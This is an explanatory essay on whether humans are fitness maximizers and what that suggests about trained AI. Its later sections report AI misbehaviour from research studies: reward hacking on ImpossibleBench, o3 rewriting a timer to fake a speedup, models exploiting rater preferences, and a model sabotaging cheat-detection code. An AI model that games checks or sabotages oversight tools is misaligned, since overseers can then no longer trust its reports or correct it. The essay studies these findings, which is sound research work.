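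Selection is still acting on human reproduction, but there is no sign that it favours an interest in inclusive fitness. It seems to favour people who start families young and spend little time in education. A maximizer might do both, but people who behave like maximizers in other ways are too rare for genetic studies to detect selection in their favour.

One commenter under Soares's post expected that humans would eventually optimize fitness directly if nothing interrupted evolution, because people who did so more would leave more descendants. This can't be ruled out, but a stronger desire for children would be far easier to evolve and would bring much of the benefit. A commenter on *Deprecated* compared evolving direct optimization to evolving an inborn ability to square numbers. Selection would be more likely to make children enjoy stacking and arranging objects, so that they learned for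 themselves how many stones would cover the floor of a hut.

### A local optimum is not an aim

Even if the objection were completely correct, and every small change to human psychology lowered fitness, it wouldn't follow that people aim at fitness. It would follow only that the human mind is at a local optimum for fitness. A dandelion's parachute may also be at a local optimum, so that a slightly larger or smaller one would leave the plant with fewer descendants, but the dandelion doesn't want anything. Likewise, a person's hunger, lust and love of music might each have the strength that best spreads that person's genes, and the person might still want food, sex and music for their own sake.

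Tekofsky argued that humans would become better at maximizing fitness given a constant environment and a few more generations. A commenter replied that this described evolution as something close to a fitness maximizer, since it selects among the available options by fitness alone, but did not show that any human was one. The objection about small changes has the same weakness, because it concerns how well selection has adjusted people's desires, not what those desires are for.

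Soares replied that being human doesn't feel like being a fitness optimizer. Tekofsky agreed but thought the feeling was irrelevant, since people could be optimizing for fitness without feeling that they were. She is right that the feeling doesn't settle the question, which is why the corrected-belief test is based on what people do.

A person can also aim at fitness and still be far from an optimum. Until somebody tells him about sperm clinics, the mutant in that test may have low fitness, lower than that of a happily married neighbour who has three children and has never thought about his genes.

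## Could humans count as maximizers in a looser sense?

Some people accept that hardly anyone plans a life around inclusive fitness, but still think humans are fitness maximizers in a looser sense. Some may say that people pursue fitness as well as their limited brains allow in an unfamiliar world. Others point to the success of the whole species, or want to define fitness to include more than genes.

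### Limited minds in a changed world

In *Deprecated*, an essay she later withdrew, Tekofsky argued that humans are mediocre fitness maximizers whose environment has changed unusually fast. She described a mediocre optimizer as one that relies on proxies or fails to carry out a solution it knows to be best. She thought humans came much closer to maximizing fitness before the industrial revolution, and especially before farming.

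Jacob Cannell made a related argument in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. He thinks a brain with that much power would fail miserably if it tried to calculate how each action affected its fitness, and that the best design pursues a complicated mixture of proxies for fitness instead. On this view, some people who never think about fitness may still be pursuing it as well as a brain can.

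Cannell is probably right that a good design would use proxies, but a bounded maximizer would treat them as shortcuts. Chess players do this when they count a queen as worth nine pawns because they can't calculate twenty moves ahead. Once a player sees that giving up her queen forces checkmate, she gives it up. If she kept it anyway, she would be playing for something other than a win. Most people treat sex, music and sweet food more like a player who keeps her queen, pursuing them even when they know it won't increase their fitness.

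The human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet people can compare mortgages and plan for retirement, which is harder than working out that a sperm donor will probably have more children than a man who doesn't donate.

The speed of change doesn't explain much either, because a maximizer would adjust as soon as it learned the facts. Tekofsky expected the adjustment to take generations, which is how a population of adaptation-executers adjusts. The blog post *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* describes a human who wants as many children as possible and can recognize sperm banks as the winning strategy, but says humans haven't been smart enough for long enough to evolve that way.

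### Humanity's numbers

Cannell's main argument is about the species. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measured evolutionary success roughly by the number of copies of human genes, and estimated that humans had done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. The estimate is reasonable, since there are over eight billion people and probably no more than 300,000 chimpanzees. He also argued that if intelligence tended to stop species from reproducing, we should find the ruins of intelligent species that had died out, such as cities built by ancient elephants.

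As far as we know, only the human lineage has ever built cities, so the lack of ruins from other lineages is weak evidence. It may just mean that this kind of intelligence is rare. The population figures are better evidence of success, but they don't show what people were trying to do.

Cannell thinks any gap between people's wants and their fitness must have had little effect overall. In the dialogue with TekhneMakre, he argues that human brains have reshaped the world according to what people want for about 10,000 years, and that the result contains an enormous number of human genes. TekhneMakre replies that people develop technology for their own reasons, and that the power it gives them has temporarily led to more copies of their DNA. To find out what people want, we should look at what they do when they don't need something as a means to something else.

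Cannell objected that the word "temporarily" assumes a decline that hasn't happened. The objection is fair, but TekhneMakre's reply doesn't depend on any forecast. Farmers who grew more grain because they feared hunger could also feed more children, whether or not they wanted a larger share of the gene pool.

A species' abundance is a poor guide to its members' motives. One commenter on Cannell's essay proposed measuring a species' success by its total body mass, and noted that only cattle do better than humans by this measure, because people breed them for food. If this kind of success made a species' members fitness maximizers, cattle would be better examples than humans.

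Cannell wrote that a population can be perfectly aligned with fitness even when nearly every member is not, and that Soares's claim is "true but uninteresting" if "humans" means individual people. His argument about the species therefore doesn't dispute the claim about individual motives. Whether that claim is interesting depends on the question. Without it, for example, it's hard to explain why someone goes to a concert.

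### Relative and absolute success

TekhneMakre also denied that the number of gene copies is evolution's score, because selection favours genes that increase their share of the gene pool. A gene can lose share even while its numbers grow quickly. In a textbook example Sotala uses, two types of organism start with 10 individuals each. The first has a fitness of 3, so its numbers triple every generation, and the second has a fitness of 4. After seven generations the first type has grown to 21,870, but the second has grown to 163,840 and makes up 88 per cent of the population.

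A gene can also gain share while the whole population shrinks. TekhneMakre described a gene A that helps its carriers compete but makes everyone reproduce a little less with each additional copy in the population. To put numbers on it, let p be A's share of the gene pool, and suppose that each individual has this many offspring:

- carriers of A: 2.1 × (1 − 0.5p)
- everyone else: 2.0 × (1 − 0.5p)

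When A is very rare, carriers have almost 2.1 offspring and non-carriers almost 2. When A makes up half the gene pool, the figures are 1.575 and 1.5. Carriers always have 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, so A always spreads. When A makes up the whole gene pool (p = 1), each individual has only 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05 offspring. A species with two parents needs an average of two offspring per individual to replace itself, so the population now falls by almost half every generation.

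The damage starts much earlier. In the simplest model of inheritance, A takes about 94 generations to rise from 1 per cent of the gene pool to half. By then, a population that began with a million members would have fallen to about 1,200.

Something similar, though less drastic, can happen in nature. Sotala describes bushes that evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The trees get more water and nutrients while they are rare, so they spread. Once all the plants are trees, they shade one another, and each spends so much energy on its trunk that it produces less fruit than the bushes did.

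TekhneMakre's gene B does the reverse of A, putting its carriers at a slight disadvantage but helping everyone reproduce. B disappears, even though a population full of carriers would have more offspring than one without it. TekhneMakre added that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers, but only while a species still has room to expand.

Another commenter under *Evolution Solved Alignment* objected that a gene could cut a species from a million members to ten and still reach a relative frequency of 100% if all ten carried it, though most people would call that outcome a failure. Cannell answered that such a gene can spread so successfully that it fails in the long run. He argued that both genes and species evolve, and that selection on larger groups counteracts genes that spread at their group's expense.

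Selection between groups does happen, but groups usually die out and split much more slowly than individuals die and reproduce. TekhneMakre seems right that the great majority of the selection that shaped humans happened within the gene pool. Calling extinction a failure is a human judgment, and a gene can spread regardless of that judgment.

A maximizer would behave differently under the two measures. Someone who wanted as many human genes as possible would pay strangers to have babies, while someone who wanted their own genes to make up a larger share would be pleased when strangers had none. Few people do either. Your share would be highest if everyone were a copy of you, and TekhneMakre reported feeling revulsion at that idea.

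### Measure or target?

Sotala goes further in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, arguing that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't the target of selection.

He imagines breeding moths whose colour depends on one gene with a light variant and a dark variant. Of his 100 moths, 36 have two light variants, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. That makes 120 copies of the light variant and 80 of the dark. He wants light moths, so he breeds only those that look light enough to him. These are all the moths with two light variants, three-quarters of the mixed ones and half of those with two dark variants.

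If each of these moths contributes 100 eggs or sperm, they pass on 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones. The fitness of the light variant is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and that of the dark variant is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The light variant's share rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent. If the same rule applies in the next generation, the average fitness of all the copies rises from 40 to about 42.

Sotala thinks he was breeding moths for lightness, and that it would be odd to say he was breeding them for fitness, since the fitness figures reflect how much he favoured the light variant. Fitness is calculated the same way when birds determine which moths survive. England's peppered moths were mostly light until soot blackened the cities and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Light moths became common again when the air became cleaner. Selection favoured different colours at different times, so Sotala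 sees no single target. He concludes that we should expect people to pursue the particular things that selection favoured, such as their children's survival, rather than fitness in general.

A commenter replied that cause and effect run in different directions in the two cases. The breeder first chooses a colour, perhaps at random, and then makes sure that moths of that colour leave more offspring. In the wild, the state of the trees determines which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour spreads as a result. Reproduction therefore seems a better description of what natural selection favours than any colour.

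Another commenter argued that selection can favour a conditional trait, such as growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. You could in principle describe fitness as a very long list of such conditions, and selection would always favour an animal that followed the whole list. No animal does, because the brain it would need would use too much energy and space.

These replies seem right about wild moths, but they don't show that people are fitness maximizers. If Sotala is right that fitness was never the target of selection, we have even less reason to expect people to aim at it. If his critics are right, selection consistently favoured reproduction and still produced animals that want warmth and food.

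### Does selection maximize anything?

Ecologists often assume that natural selection maximizes fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that this assumption can be justified. The philosopher Jonathan Birch tries to sort out the dispute in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016). Some people mean that selection raises the average fitness of a population, and others mean that it leads individuals to maximize their own fitness. Either claim can be about where evolution stops or the direction in which it moves. That makes four claims, and in *Fitness Maximization* (2017), Birch argues that none of them implies any of the others.

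Gene A is a counterexample to the claim that selection always moves a population toward higher average fitness. Birch's example for individuals is sickle-cell anaemia. One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects people against malaria, but two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose that people with no copy have 10 per cent lower fitness than people with one, and people with two have 80 per cent lower fitness. Selection then keeps the variant at one-ninth of all copies of the gene, and only about a fifth of people have the fittest combination. That combination doesn't spread further because children receive their parents' variants in new combinations.

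Average fitness can fall, although the statistician Ronald Fisher seemed to have proved otherwise in 1930. According to his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", average fitness rises at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, and a variance is never negative. But Fisher himself constructed an example in which average fitness falls. In 1972 George Price explained that the theorem covers only part of the change in average fitness, because it treats the average effect of each gene variant as fixed.

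When gene A makes up half the gene pool, the average individual has 1.5375 offspring. If the factor (1 − 0.5p) stayed fixed, A's larger share in the next generation would raise that average by about 0.001, as the theorem predicts. But the factor falls as A spreads, which the theorem leaves out, so the average drops by about 0.012.

Birch objects to calling the small gain the effect of selection, because the same selection causes the larger loss. In *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, the biologist Alan Grafen defends the theorem's biological meaning and thinks Fisher had "a robust and simple intuition" but explained it poorly. Even if Grafen is right, the theorem can hold in every generation while a population dies out.

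Grafen has also tried to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing fitness, in a project he calls Formal Darwinism. He represents an organism as choosing, from a set of possible behaviours or body plans, the one that maximizes some quantity. He then proves links between such choices and changes in gene frequencies. For example, if every individual does the best it can, no possible variant is associated with higher fitness. If individuals differ in fitness, gene frequencies change according to how closely each gene is associated with fitness. His first version assumed that individuals don't affect one another's fitness. A later version allows for social behaviour, but only if the quantity being maximized is inclusive fitness.

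Birch accepts Grafen's proofs but doubts that they show maximization. Suppose the fittest individuals have one copy of each of two gene variants, and the whole population has this combination. Everyone is then as fit as possible, so selection has nothing to improve. But only half of their children will inherit the same combination, and the other half will be less fit. Grafen had pointed out such cases himself. His proofs also don't show that small improvements will add up, since some populations cycle, with each type beating the last as in rock-paper-scissors.

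Birch suggests looking for the conditions under which selection leads to the best available trait. One is that the environment stays much the same for long enough. Human environments have changed a great deal since farming began, so theory gives us little reason to expect that people today even behave as if they were maximizing fitness.

The philosopher Samir Okasha reached a similar conclusion in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha found no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximizes fitness, so biologists have to check it case by case. He also thinks it often makes sense to describe organisms as if they had goals, but that describing natural selection this way tends to cause confusion. In the abstract of his chapter *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, he notes that selection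 pushes populations uphill toward higher fitness only under particular conditions, and usually not by the steepest route.

Okasha holds that an organism resembles an agent only if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, its own fitness. Some genes don't fit this pattern. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, stop the plant from making pollen. Plants generally inherit mitochondria through seeds and not pollen, so such genes can spread even if the plant passes on fewer copies of its other genes. Wilson replies that this unity of purpose must come in degrees, because otherwise few organisms would have it.

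Even complete unity wouldn't show what an animal wants. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) gives an example of as-if talk about goals. Biologists may say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it, without believing that she has any such thoughts. What an animal responds to can also differ from what makes the response useful. Some plankton move up and down each day in response to light, but the movement probably helped their ancestors reproduce by keeping them away from predators.

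Grafen and his critics therefore disagree about what selection does to populations and behaviour, and the outcome of their dispute does not affect the claim about individual motives.

### Survival in any form

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, has proposed a much broader reading of natural selection, as favouring whatever tends to exist. This includes genes that get copied, memorable ideas, useful tools and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. By this standard, people could be doing very well even if they have few children, because humanity might spread to other galaxies and last for a very long time.

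The usual reply is that selection doesn't protect species. It can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction, as with gene A. But Grace deliberately included more than the selection of genes, so this doesn't quite answer her.

A better objection is that the standard is too easy to meet, since a rock can last for a billion years without doing anything. Survival is also useful for almost any aim, so people who want there to be music in a thousand years have a reason to keep humanity going even if they don't care about survival for its own sake. TekhneMakre argued that selection among our own ancestors did far more to shape human beings than the general tendency of durable and copied things to become common.

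Grace acknowledged that people aren't trying as hard as they can to make humanity last, just as they aren't trying to have as many children as they can. Her argument, like Cannell's, is about how humanity turns out, so it doesn't affect the claim about individual motives.

### DNA or copied information?

Soares's example of children who live on as minds in computers raises the related problem of whether their parents' fitness has fallen to zero if the children have no DNA. For our ancestors, copying DNA and copying the information in it were the same event, so selection favoured both. We can't learn from history which of them mattered, because no family ever kept one and lost the other.

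A commenter replying to Grace concluded that the past record can be extended to such a future in two incompatible ways, neither of them correct. This seems right. If biologists decided that "genetic" means DNA, they would be choosing how to use a word, not discovering what selection had favoured all along.

If people wanted only to have their genetic information copied, they would gladly buy disks to store it on. A person's genome, counting the DNA from both parents, takes up about 1.5 gigabytes, so a 20-terabyte disk could hold about 13,000 copies. Most people would see no point in doing this.

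A defender could say that a copy counts only if it can make further copies. In that case, parents of digital children should want to know whether the software still contains their genetic sequences and will pass them on, but few would think to ask. Some people even look forward to a future without DNA, and TekhneMakre claimed to be "actively hoping and plotting" for one.

The ambiguity makes it unclear whether digital children would count toward fitness, but it matters much less for the choices people face now. For example, a man who doesn't answer a sperm bank's questionnaire gives up copies of both his DNA and the information in it.

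### Genes and culture together

One commenter under Soares's post argued that people look much more like maximizers if we count the spread of "memes" as well as genes and take a long enough view. Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976 for ideas and habits that people copy from one another. The commenter argued that someone who cares about the next thousand years should put the survival of the group ahead of having the most babies now, and thought religions generally do this.

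This proposal fits art better than the others. Franz Schubert had no known children, but people still sing his songs two centuries later. The proposal also applies to teachers, inventors and anyone who raises an adopted child.

Unlike Cannell and Grace, the commenter suggested something that individuals might aim at. But a maximizer needs to be able to compare outcomes. Hamilton's rule can be used to work out how many nieces are worth one child, but there is no similar rule for how many listeners are worth one child. Unless someone sets that number in advance, almost any life can count as maximizing the total, including a life with no children or a life with no songs.

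Spreading one's beliefs can also conflict with having children. The Shakers, a Christian sect that requires celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. People who joined helped to spread the sect's beliefs but gave up having any further children. Without a way to weigh one against the other, we can't say whether joining raised or lowered their combined fitness.

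Even if we ignore genes, few people try to spread as much culture as possible, because they also care whether ideas are true or beautiful. Suppose a composer learns that an advertising jingle would reach a hundred million people, while her string quartet will reach a thousand. She might write the jingle for the money, but she would hardly conclude that she had wanted to write it all along. A historian who found that a false story spread faster than the true one wouldn't normally switch to teaching the false one.

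The proposal is also better at explaining why people make art than why they enjoy it. Most people who love music don't compose or perform, and listening to Schubert through headphones passes nothing on to anyone. Someone who cared only about spreading Schubert's music would do better to play it aloud.

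## What does the human case suggest about trained AI systems?

Soares wrote about human motives to draw a lesson about AI. Developers train an AI model by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to score better. Natural selection also favoured whatever did well by one measure, and it produced people who want music, sweets and small families. Soares infers that an AI trained to promote human welfare may instead want something that merely accompanied human welfare during training, as sweetness once accompanied energy.

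Soares expects the gap to widen as the AI becomes more capable, because a more capable mind has more options. He argues that the best options by any measure tend to be extreme, and that ideas that match in ordinary cases can differ widely in extreme ones.

Suppose an AI ranks its options by a proxy that has a correlation of 0.8 with what its developers want, and both follow a bell curve. If the AI picks the best of ten options, its choice will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy and 1.23 on the real goal. With a million options, the figures are 4.86 and 3.89. The gap between the proxy and the goal triples, but the developers still get a much better result. Soares's worry is more serious where new abilities bring new kinds of options that break the old correlation, as calorie-free sweeteners broke the link between sweetness and calories.

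Soares's stronger claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only as people value genetic fitness. He argues that parents' love for their children doesn't show that selection came close enough to making people value genetic fitness, because parents would still love children who had no DNA. He imagines AIs inventing "goodness-condoms", which would give them whatever they get out of goodness without benefiting anyone.

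Unlike the claim about humans, the stronger claim holds only if an AI is powerful enough to reshape the world and people can't correct it in time. Soares mentions a common reply: an AI will live among others who treat it better if they can trust it, and similar pressures made humans honest and cooperative. He calls this wishful thinking but leaves his reasons for another occasion, so his post does little to refute it.

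### How AI training differs from natural selection

Quintin Pope's main objection is that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through learning and rewards, whereas AI training acts directly on the model that people will use. Modern AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a method called gradient descent works out how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score, and adjusts all the weights accordingly.

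In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection makes one small adjustment to the starting conditions in that time, and doesn't correct a person who starts to value the wrong things. In the comments under Soares's post, Pope compared this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can control only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff.

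The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour doesn't. Human abilities made a similar jump, which Pope attributes to culture. Until people could pass on what they had learned, nearly all of it died with them. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. AI developers don't discard a billion steps of learning for every one they keep, so he sees no reason to expect the same jump in AI.

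Pope also denies that humans are an example of a mind that learned in one environment and then went wrong in another. A child born today learns from ice cream and films from the start. He describes ancient and modern people as separate "training runs" of the same learning system, so it isn't surprising that they turn out differently.

This is right about many tastes but doesn't cover every case. Many of the women who took the pill in the 1960s had grown up without it and didn't need new values to use it. Soares's argument is about cases like this, where minds keep their old wants when their options change.

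Pope also replies that selection couldn't give our ancestors a desire for inclusive fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI will have a concept of human values during training. Large language models, which learn from text, can already explain in some detail what people value.

James Payor, who disputed Pope's view of our ancestors' concepts, also thought Pope overstated the difference between evolution and gradient descent. A network has no separate compartment for values that gradient descent could find and set correctly. Gradient descent favours whichever small changes improve the results, however they do it, and Payor considered it as blind as evolution in this respect. He expected it to build a mess that later training wouldn't tidy up. As possible evidence, he cited a 2022 paper on language models that fill in missing text in the middle of a passage. Models learn this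 easily if they practise it from the start of training, but it is hard to add afterwards.

Suppose one model helps users because it cares about them, and another because it wants a high rating. If they give the same answers in training, they get the same scores, so nothing in the scores would make gradient descent turn the second into the first. The second model could keep wanting a high rating even if it understood human welfare well.

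Payor is right that a good score doesn't reveal a motive, but developers have much more control than natural selection had, as Pope points out. If they suspect that a model is only after ratings, they can invent situations in which that motive and the intended one lead to different answers, and train on those. How far this helps depends on whether they think of the right situations.

*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about evolution and AI training, makes a more practical case for Pope's side. Its character Simplicia points out that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for. That is a strong reason to expect competent performance in situations like those in training, but a weaker reason for confidence about what a model would do with options it has never had. Human behavior stopped maximizing fitness when people gained options their ancestors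 never had.

### Two hopeful readings of human history

Kaj Sotala draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, arguing that people still pursue most of what selection favoured in them. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained on human values alone would keep them as it became more capable. Developers can also reward the same thing throughout training, which selection didn't do.

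This is a fair point about how durable wants can be, but it is reassuring only if training instils the right wants. The human taste for sugar has lasted, and people now satisfy it with diet cola, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI with an equally durable desire for signs of human approval might find ways to produce those signs even when people don't approve.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell bases his reading on the success of the human species. He thinks the proper parallel to an AI disaster would be people dying out because intelligence had stopped them from reproducing. He writes that if AI turned out as well for people as people have for their genes, it would match "the positive singularity of our wildest dreams".

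He also says that selection can restore a weakened desire for children. Developers have a similar safeguard while they can withdraw a bad model and train another, but Soares is worried about an AI that has taken control and could prevent them from doing so. The human population also grew partly as a side effect of what people wanted for themselves, whereas an AI might be able to get what it wanted without keeping any people alive.

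### The dispute since 2025

In January 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, reviewed the debate. He agreed with Pope that natural selection is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it, and thought learning within a lifetime was a closer match. But he argued that Soares's conclusion could hold even without the analogy to evolution.

Byrnes imagines a minor god called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted each of them to be as fit as possible. She gives them pain to prevent injuries, a sweet tooth so that they eat well, and a liking for high viewpoints so that they survey the land. She tests the design in Africa, is satisfied, and comes back in 2025. She finds people taking Ozempic because they don't like the hunger she gave them, and sitting indoors admiring views in video games. They still have the drives she designed, but she could hardly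 have predicted how they would act on them.

The surprises continue because people come up with ideas, discard the ones that fail, and build on the rest, which repeatedly puts them in situations their drives didn't evolve for. People can discover that their beliefs are mistaken, since a bridge built on bad physics falls down, but nothing corrects their wants as reliably. Byrnes expects the same of an AI that can do open-ended research by itself. He thought the public models of early 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree, so his argument was about later ones.

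Byrnes also gives the optimists' best argument, that knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. For example, he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If training can give an AI preferences like this, they could guide it even when its work is well beyond what people understand. Byrnes questions whether the preferences would last through repeated upheavals in the AI's ideas. He leans towards pessimism, but adds "although who knows".

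The story of Ev is a better argument than the one from evolution because it doesn't depend on how selection works. It shows that a designer should expect surprises, though it doesn't show that they will be disastrous. Ev also stayed away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their models and step in. Byrnes accepts that this difference matters a great deal, but doubts that people will stay closely involved once AIs can do the research alone.

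Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. The argument from evolution is in the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For".

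One of the book's examples is ice cream. Aliens who studied our ancestors closely might have predicted that people would crave fat, sugar and salt. But bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream does, so they would have had no particular reason to predict a frozen dessert. In the same way, the book argues, someone who knew in detail how an AI was trained still couldn't predict what it would choose if it could choose almost anything.

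The aliens would have been roughly right, though. They expected something rich and sweet, and ice cream is both. If developers' predictions about AI were off by only that much, most people would be relieved. Diet drinks, which have the sweetness of sugar without the calories, are a more worrying comparison.

*A lot of people want kids*, an article on the book's website, replies to readers who think parental love shows that selection succeeded. It claims that people have accepted every technology that gave them more of what they like, such as tastier food or sex without reproduction, and that they might one day give up their genomes for longer and healthier lives. It argues that an AI that cared about friendliness in this way would eventually replace it with something people would consider pointless. The claim about technology is too sweeping, because most people don't take cocaine even though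 it gives intense pleasure. People can refuse a more direct source of pleasure because they care about other things, and an AI might do the same.

Reactions to the book were divided. *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up of reviews, reports that Byrnes agreed with about 90 per cent of the book. He disputed some of the reasoning but thought several independent arguments led to the same conclusion.

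A critical essay, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, argues that the book used the wrong comparison. Developers decide what a model reads and what it is rewarded for, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Over some ten thousand years, people turned wolves into dogs, which have lower levels of stress hormones and respond warmly to human faces. Most breeds seldom attack anyone unprovoked. According to the essay, gradient descent should do better than breeding because it doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations and can work with complex concepts that no dog's genes contain.

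This correction is useful because nobody chose what our ancestors would be rewarded for. But dogs have never had much power over us, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how they would use it. The essay admits this and suggests that superintelligent dogs might replace people with better owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human could. It concludes that no comparison can replace studying how trained models behave.

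### What trained models pursue

Researchers can test this by training a model in a setting where two goals lead to the same behaviour, and then separating the goals. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to reach a coin in a video game, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. It had learned to pursue a correlate of the goal, as people did with sweetness. The mistake became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, which supports Pope's view that developers can correct such errors once they notice them.

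Recent studies of language models have looked more at whether they pursue the score itself. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of programming tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so any model that passes has put the tests ahead of the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, though some of these passes may reflect a guess that the tests were right and the instructions wrong. Stricter wording cut GPT-5's pass rate on a simpler set from over 80 per cent to about 1 per cent, but helped much less on harder tasks.

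METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks in which it could see how the scoring worked. On a broader set of tasks, it did so in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. In one case, METR asked it to make a program faster, and it rewrote the timer to show a fast result. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation here, because when METR asked o3 ten times whether such a strategy was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. The behaviour resembles that of someone who drinks diet cola for its sweetness while knowing that it provides almost no energy.

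Even so, a model that games a test may not be aiming for a high score. It may only have a habit of making tests pass because this earned rewards in training, much as an adaptation-executer follows a drive. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment that helps to distinguish these possibilities. They gave a model invented documents describing 52 odd preferences of the automated raters that score models in training, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. After they trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences, it also exploited the other five, which it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It seems to have learned to give the raters whatever it believed they liked. The researchers set out to produce this result, so it shows that a model can learn such an aim but doesn't show that ordinary training often teaches it.

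In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a later Anthropic study, which used tasks from the company's real training. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and around the same time it began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. When asked to work on code for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. If the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated on nearly every task, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. What the model learned from a reward therefore depended partly on how its instructions had described the behaviour, and natural selection had no way to give our ancestors such instructions.

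A model that cared only about its score would be very different from a human. If the score corresponds to genetic fitness, the model would be like a fitness maximizer, which selection failed to produce. If the score corresponds to the brain's reward signals, as Pope's comparison with learning implies, the model would be like a person who wants only pleasure, whereas most people say they would refuse Nozick's experience machine. Developers of such a model would have a different problem from the one Soares described. Training would have succeeded in making the model care about its score, but the model would behave well only where good behaviour scored well.

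The corrected-belief test could help distinguish these cases. Researchers could convince a model that the raters' preferences had changed, or that nobody would score its next piece of work. A model whose goal was the score would change its behaviour at once, while one with a habit of passing tests would probably carry on as before. As with people, the test works only if the model believes what it is told, and a model that has been through many artificial tests may have good reason to doubt it.
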